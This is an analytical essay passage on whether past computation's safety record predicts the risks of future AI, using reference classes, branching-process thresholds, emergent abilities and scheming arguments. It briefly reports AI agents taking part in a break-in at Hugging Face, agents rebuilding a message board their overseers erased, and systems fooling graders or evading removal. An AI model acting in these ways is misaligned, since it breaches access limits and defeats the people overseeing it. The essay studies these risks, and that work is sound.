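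Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned against creating mirror life. *The story of mirror life* (2025) notes that the paper's 38 authors include Jack Szostak and Craig Venter, both well known for their efforts to build simple cells. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Katarzyna Adamala compares molecules to hands and gloves, where a left glove doesn't fit a right hand. Immune systems, predators and viruses might therefore fail to recognize a mirror bacterium or attack it effectively. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, summarize the accompanying technical report's worst possibilities, in which mirror organisms spread across the world, fatally infect people and drive plant and animal species to extinction.

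No mirror bacterium is known to have harmed anything in billions of years, probably because none has ever existed. Evolution changes a cell a little at a time, and a cell with half its molecules reversed wouldn't work, because its parts wouldn't fit together. An ordinary bacterium could become one of Davis's simplest hybrids through a single accident, but it would need thousands of changes to become a mirror bacterium and couldn't survive the stages in between. Chemists might still make one, because they can direct their search and build the parts outside a living cell. Mirror-image forms may have existed near the origin of life and died out, but we could learn little from that about a mirror version of a modern bacterium living among animals whose defenses evolved against the usual form.

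Davis's argument about genes working together doesn't apply to mirror bacteria either, because their parts would all match one another, as in the working design they were copied from. A better reason for hope is that a mirror bacterium might starve, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and a mirror bacterium that used sunlight could make its own food from carbon dioxide.

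The size of the risk is still uncertain, and the natural record can't help to settle it because there have probably been no trials. IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity?* quotes Michael Kay, a member of the group, as saying there isn't enough information for a definitive estimate. The group wants more research on the danger but no work aimed at creating the bacteria. Venter's institute, JCVI, says the ability to create them is at least a decade away, and *The story of mirror life* gives estimates of 10 to 50 years. *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) announced meetings in France, Britain and Singapore to examine the group's findings.

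### Four conditions

A natural record is good evidence that an experiment is safe only if it meets four conditions:

- **Same process.** Nature did what people now propose to do, in the respects that could cause the disaster.
- **Intensity.** Nature did it with at least as much of whatever makes it dangerous.
- **Number.** Nature did it many times, compared with how often people will.
- **Trace.** A disaster would have left a sign that somebody could see and would have recognized.

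| Proposed experiment | Same process | Intensity | Number | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC collisions | Yes, in suitable stars | Greater in nature | Very many | Yes |
| Bacteria with one foreign gene | Probably | Probably similar | Probably many | Only if the outbreak was large |
| A uranium bomb, judged by Oklo | No | Far lower in nature | Sixteen known reactors | Probably |
| Mirror bacteria | No known case | No known case | Probably none | Nothing to leave one |

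The argument needs a very large number of past collisions. If cosmic rays were all iron, as supposed earlier, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.7 × 10^-20 on the chance of disaster per collision, based on the Earth's record alone. Over the LHC's 10^17 collisions, this comes to about 0.17%, which is far too high a risk to take with everyone's life. Including the stars lowers the limit because they supply many more collisions. Physicists also had a separate reason for confidence, since they expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once.

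Intensity requires the most judgment, because we have to know which quantity matters. For colliders, it is the energy of each collision. For a uranium bomb, it is the concentration of uranium-235 and the speed of assembly, not the total amount of fission.

### Computation against the four conditions

The number of operations, like the total fission at Oklo, is a poor measure of intensity. A better one is how much directed optimization a single system can apply to the world outside it. By this measure, the three versions of the argument from past computation fail at different points.

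Stars and weather easily meet the condition of number, but they aren't the same process as AI in any respect that could cause a takeover, and their intensity is close to zero. They may also fail the condition of trace, since astronomers could miss a small runaway on a distant planet and the anthropic shadow could hide a large one on Earth. Natural selection and the brains it produced are more similar to AI and more intense, but their record includes disasters that, according to the argument, never happened.

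**Ordinary software.** This version does best on trace, since people have been present throughout and would have noticed an unrecoverable runaway. It also has many trials, even if identical copies of a program count as one. But a program with fixed behavior can't change its approach when something stops it, so the software record lacks the feature that makes advanced AI worrying, and its intensity is correspondingly low. The process looks the same because software and AI run on the same hardware. An agent that writes and runs its own code doesn't meet all four conditions, as a new payroll program does.

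**Machine learning.** Developers still train neural networks by gradient descent, so the process is the same as before, or nearly so. The main difficulty is intensity. Cosmic rays had already exceeded the LHC's energy before anyone built it, whereas developers train a new leading AI model to surpass every earlier one. There have also been few trials near the new model's level, because the most capable models are recent. A completed disaster would be obvious, but an early stage might not be. OpenAI, for example, took a week to discover its agents' part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The record is much better evidence about models that stay within its range. If a developer trains another image classifier like those of 2015 and uses it for the same job, earlier developers have already run that experiment many times.

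## Whether past computation is a fair comparison for future AI

Premise 3 is that the computation people now propose is relevantly similar to past computation. An AI agent belongs to several classes of computation with different safety records, so to use premise 3 we have to decide which record applies.

### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so he should stay at home according to the first statistic and go according to the second. Statistics on English people with tuberculosis would fit him better, but he may not have them.

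Choosing which past computation to compare with future AI is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. For AI, narrowness and reliability conflict, because the most capable agents form the narrowest class but have the shortest record. We could also narrow the class in different ways, such as to agents from one developer or to agents with open internet access. Reichenbach's advice doesn't settle which to choose if both records are reliable but differ.

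Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem arises however we define probability, not just when we define it as a frequency. If probability is a physical tendency, we still have to say which setup has the tendency. If it is a degree of belief, we have to say which evidence should guide the belief, and a theory that lets us believe whatever we like gives no guidance. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise concludes that the real difficulty is finding the objective facts that should constrain our beliefs about a single case. Hájek's own answer is that probabilities are always relative to some condition. On that view, "the chance that AI causes a disaster" is incomplete until we say what kind of AI we mean and how people use it.

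### A test based on causes

*The propensity theory* (2007) proposes to solve the problem by analyzing what causes an outcome. A similar idea gives a test for premise 3: a reference class is suitable for estimating the risk of an event if its members share the causes that would produce the event.

Suppose engineers want to know how likely a new concrete dam is to burst. The fact that millions of concrete pavements have never burst doesn't help them estimate this, because dams burst under the pressure of water and pavements don't hold any back. The record of an old earth dam is more useful, even though it is made of a different material, because it also holds back water.

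One weakness of the test is that we have to know what would cause an unrecoverable runaway, and nobody has seen an AI cause one. But smaller runaways have happened. The Slammer worm copied itself, Ofria's digital organisms got past a test meant to remove them, and humans found ways around the limits that hold back other animals. These cases, and arguments about advanced AI, suggest six features that could matter.

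| Feature | Physical processes without life | Ordinary software | Machine learning before 2020 | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directedness | Slight; some settle into a stable state | People choose the goal and usually write the steps | Strong during training, usually little afterward | Strong during training; agents also search for solutions as they work |
| Model of the world | None | Only what programmers put in | Usually limited to one game or kind of data | Broad, with gaps |
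| Planning over long tasks | None | Within fixed problems, such as finding a route | Within games such as Go | Software tasks that take people many hours |
| Acting through tools | None | Only in ways programmers provided for | Rare | Agents write and run code and operate other programs |
| Copying itself | Rare, though fires spread | Worms and viruses, usually because people wrote them to | No known case | Agents can start other agents; to copy itself, a model needs its own files and powerful computers |
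| Pressure to evade correction | None | Malware and some digital organisms | Slight; a few systems learned to fool their graders | Some, because stopping an agent also stops its task |

Each of these features has appeared in some ordinary software, but few programs have had several at once. A worm copies itself but can't plan, and a chess program plans but can act only on the board. As with Davis's hybrid bacteria, there is far more past experience with single changes than with combinations. Machine learning systems from before 2020 are a closer comparison, but nearly all of them were limited to one narrow task.

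The pressure to evade correction is the most disputed feature. Training rewards an agent for finishing its task, and it can't finish if someone stops it. If training also rewards agents for getting around obstacles, they may learn to treat a monitor as another obstacle. OpenAI's agents did rebuild the message board that the company's staff had erased. But developers also train models to accept limits, so we can't work out the overall effect from theory alone.

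A system can have all six features without being dangerous. A human employee has a broad model of the world, makes long plans, uses tools and sometimes has reasons to avoid correction, and most employees never do anything terrible. If we used people as the reference class for AI agents, the record would be mixed but far from hopeless. But each person lives among others of roughly equal ability who can notice and stop them, and nobody can make a thousand copies of themselves overnight. The human record is therefore a reasonable guide to AI agents only while people, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, can still match those agents.

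### What changes at a threshold

All six features are matters of degree. If agents acquire them gradually, each generation differs only slightly from the one before, so a defender of premise 3 can argue that the earlier generation's safety record should carry over. But a small change in a cause can make a large difference to the outcome, as a branching process shows.

Suppose one event can trigger others, which can trigger more. The events might be break-ins that give an agent access to further computers, or copies of a program that make copies of their own. If each event triggers m others on average, and m is below 1, the average number of events in a chain is

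1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m).

Every such chain eventually dies out. Above 1, some chains never stop. If the number of events that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of independent events, the share s of chains that never stop is the positive solution of

s = 1 − e^(−ms).

| Average triggered by each event (m) | Average events in a chain | Chains that never stop |
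|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | None |
| 0.9 | 10 | None |
| 0.99 | 100 | None |
| 1.01 | Infinite | 2% |
| 1.5 | Infinite | 58% |

If each event triggers 0.99 further events on average, a million chains of events would all die out, but we could not learn from them what happens at 1.01. Even a record from above the threshold of 1 can mislead. At 1.01, 98% of chains still die out, and these contain about 101 events on average, nearly the same as at 0.99. The chance that the first 50 chains all die out is 37%, and we would need to see about 150 chains before that chance fell to 5%.

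A safe record under one set of conditions can be a poor guide to what happens under another. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which an American hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected. Most of the bomb's lithium was lithium-7, which the designers had treated as nearly inert. Slow neutrons leave lithium-7 almost unchanged, but the fast neutrons in the explosion split it, producing extra fuel for the fusion reaction. The designers could not have predicted this from how lithium-7 behaves with slow neutrons, however often they had observed it.

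The branching process also gives some reasons for hope. In the model a chain can go on forever, but a real one runs out of targets, as Slammer did, and people can lower m by fixing flaws and disconnecting machines. Chains also get longer as m nears the threshold. The average goes from 2 events to 10 to 100 as m rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, so someone who measures chains can see the threshold coming before any disaster has happened. Just above the threshold, growth is slow. At 1.01, the expected number of events doubles about every 70 generations, which would take more than two months if each generation lasted a day.

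There would be much less warning if m jumped from 0.5 to 1.5 between one model and the next, or if a generation lasted seconds. So the case for relying on past AI depends on how much m changes between models, how long a generation lasts, and whether anyone is measuring m.

### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, center their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on the point at which AI could overpower the people who made it. They argue that until then, developers can study a failure and try again. A serious failure after that point would leave nobody to try again, so the developers' methods have to work the first time in conditions they have never tested. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers can take apart on the ground but can barely touch after launch.

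If an AI system behaves well only because it could not succeed by behaving badly, its good behavior could end when it becomes able to succeed, even if its capability grows gradually. A comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* makes this point: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." Similarly, if a prisoner never tries to escape while his door is locked, that is weak evidence about what he would do if it were open, however slowly the lock rusts away.

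*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* disagrees. It criticizes the book for describing accidents with reactors and spacecraft without mentioning all the reactors that worked and spacecraft that returned. The book also describes people climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a larger reward but the unseen top rung explodes and kills everyone. The reviewer replies that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest the world is like this.

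This is a weak answer to the ladder analogy, because everyone on such a ladder has had good experiences so far. Those experiences are better evidence against the claim that AI would show hostile goals as soon as it became moderately capable. The analogy is also weak, because it assumes the ladder is in the dark, while people can study AI models as they build them. By the time a model could overpower its makers, they would have slightly weaker models to help them watch it. Lessons from models that couldn't overpower their makers would still have to apply to models that could, but gradual progress can make the difference between those models smaller.

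How far lessons from earlier models must generalize also depends on what the last models we can observe before the threshold are like. According to a review in Lawfare, the book's thesis depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give AI the goals we want, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. The threshold argument explains why a record from before the threshold can't prove safety after it, but it doesn't answer any of these questions. Someone could accept the argument and still think that the systems on both sides of the threshold will be well behaved.

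### The case for continuity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's future will resemble the history of other technologies. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides the path from invention to effect into four stages, each with its own speed limits. Researchers develop a method, such as language models. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that writes code. Individuals begin to use these products, and organizations and laws eventually adapt to them.

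In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. This gives society many chances to observe the effects and adjust. They therefore deny, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Their argument doesn't require AI progress to stall. They warn readers of the guide against becoming more sympathetic to its thesis because a new model disappoints them, or less sympathetic because of a breakthrough. On their view, even an AI that improved its own design would run into external limits.

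This is a better defense of premise 3 than the claim that all computers do similar arithmetic. On this view, the factors that controlled the effects of earlier technologies, such as slow organizations and cautious regulators, will still be there when AI is much more capable.

In their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) cite internet worms as a precedent. Worms were an entirely new kind of attack and did billions of dollars of damage, but people responded with better patching, safer operating systems and payments for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. Automated tools have also been far better than unaided experts at finding flaws for years. Anyone could download these tools, yet they mostly helped defenders, who could test their own systems more thoroughly than an outsider could. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had an overwhelming advantage for a time,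 and they don't expect the transition to more capable AI to be smooth by default.

The argument about slow deployment covers only part of the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt a technology. An agent that escapes from a test doesn't have to wait either. Most of the activity in the break-in at Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI had not released, so that harm came from development rather than deployment.

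The guide's case for safety relies on a separate claim that people can control AI without first making sure it has the right goals, and that doing so "doesn’t even seem particularly hard". The incidents of 2026 are some evidence against this, but they are not conclusive because those tests ran without the usual safeguards.

*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project, which published a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, rejects three claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that control alone is enough.

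The two sides disagree less about what agents can now do than their titles suggest. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three coauthors objected that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they still thought the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Both sides therefore accept the table's entry for long planning, but they disagree about what follows from it.

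### Whether abilities appear suddenly

If new abilities appeared without warning, we would learn little about the next model from even a careful study of the current one. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks, including some arithmetic, on which smaller models did no better than chance while larger ones did far better. They could not have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

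Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. The score is then p^10, which is 0.1% when p is 0.5, 35% when p is 0.9, and 90% when p is 0.99. As p rises steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

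Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in ability in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring methods, one of which gives credit only for an exact match. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jump became a smooth rise. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by using all-or-nothing scoring.

Later work shows that the choice of score doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until models reached a particular level of accuracy at predicting text, and then improved. This happened even with scoring that gave partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found that extra training on a task made the ability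 appear in weaker models. They used this to predict, in some cases, when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. An ability can therefore appear abruptly and still be predictable a short way ahead.

All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate for safety. If an attack has 100 steps and fails when any one of them fails, an agent that completes each step 95% of the time will succeed in 0.6% of its attempts. At 99% per step it will succeed in 37%, and at 99.9% in 90%. (Agents that can retry a failed step would succeed more often.) The jump in completed attacks would be real, even though the agent's skill improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a smoother measure would reveal the trend. That is a reason to measure individual steps instead of waiting for a completed attack, since an agent can improve a lot before any attack succeeds.

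### What networks' good generalization shows

Past machine learning can also count against particular arguments for danger. One concerns scheming, in which an AI pursues its own goals while deceiving people into thinking it shares theirs. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers the argument that a schemer could have almost any goal, whereas a system that behaves well for honest reasons can have only a few. If there are far more possible schemers, training seems more likely to produce one.

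In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would have predicted that neural networks don't work. Suppose a network has learned from labeled pictures and must now label 1,000 new ones as "cat" or "not cat". Only about one in 10^161 of the possible sets of labels is at least 90% correct. If we judged only by counting, we would expect the network to memorize its training pictures and guess at the rest (overfitting). In practice, networks often do well on new pictures.

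Training can reach the bad solutions. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks memorized the labels perfectly. When trained with the correct labels, the same networks did well on new pictures. Training evidently favors some solutions heavily over others, so treating them all as equally likely gives the wrong answer.

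One reply is that this is hindsight, because engineers spent years finding methods that avoid overfitting and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. This reply has some merit, but Zhang and colleagues also found that networks still generalized fairly well without the standard techniques for preventing memorization, so good generalization was partly a property of the networks and the usual way of training them.

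Another reply is that the counting argument depends on a condition. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form, in which the more numerous kind of outcome is more likely only if there is no strong reason to expect the other kind. Carlsmith gives more weight to a loose version, in which many goals would lead a system to scheme, so we should take scheming seriously until we know why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope's example shows that training can supply such a reason, but not that it will do so for an AI's goals.

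The most important reply is that future conditions may differ from past ones. New test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, so they are exchangeable with them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed what can happen when the situation changes. They trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end. It still played skilfully, but it had learned to pursue the end of the level rather than the coin.

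When the researchers moved the coin in just a few percent of the training levels, the program missed it much less often. Optimists can take this as a sign that a little variety in training prevents many such failures. But this fix required examples of the new situation, and developers can't supply a real example of a world in which an AI is able to overpower them. A schemer would also have every reason to do well on ordinary tests, so high scores on new data don't distinguish it from an honest system.

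Belrose and Pope therefore weaken one argument for danger. Their comparison is fair because future networks will probably share the features of training that prevent overfitting. Removing an argument for danger does not show that future AI is safe, and their title claims only to remove the argument.

### What would favor each side

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer a theory that anyone could test with data. This is largely true of the final event they predict, since nobody could use the result of that test. But the two views also disagree about things researchers could observe earlier.

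| Observation | Result that would favor continuity | Result that would favor a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Further events that each breach triggers | The average stays well below one as agents improve | The average climbs toward one or jumps between models |
| Safeguards developed on weaker models | They keep working on stronger models, at the rates researchers forecast | They work for several generations and then fail without warning |
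| Behavior when a model believes nobody could stop it | No worse than when it knows people are watching | Much worse |
| Forecasting world events and persuading people to act against their own interests | AI does not clearly beat trained people | AI beats them by a wide margin |

The row on forecasting and persuasion comes from a prediction in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They think trained people with simple tools already achieve most of what is possible in such tasks, so extra computation would not give AI the kind of lead it has in chess. A large lead would mean that people can't match AI at skills useful for taking control.

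Researchers could come closest to the conditions Yudkowsky and Soares worry about by testing what a model does when it believes nobody could stop it. This test is also the hardest to do well, because they would have to convince the model of something false, and models can often recognize a test. Bad behavior would therefore be more informative than good behavior, which might mean only that the model recognized the test.

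The number of further events each breach triggers is easier to measure, if companies report breaches in enough detail to show which ones led to others. The Hugging Face case is one such chain of breaches, but one chain isn't enough to estimate the average number per breach.

Narayanan and Kapoor want more measurement too. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents, into an early warning system that detects when agents have the capabilities needed for large effects in particular fields. They don't think these capabilities are always enough to produce such effects. They concede that they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, because the ideas within their view are so closely connected, as are those within the rival view.
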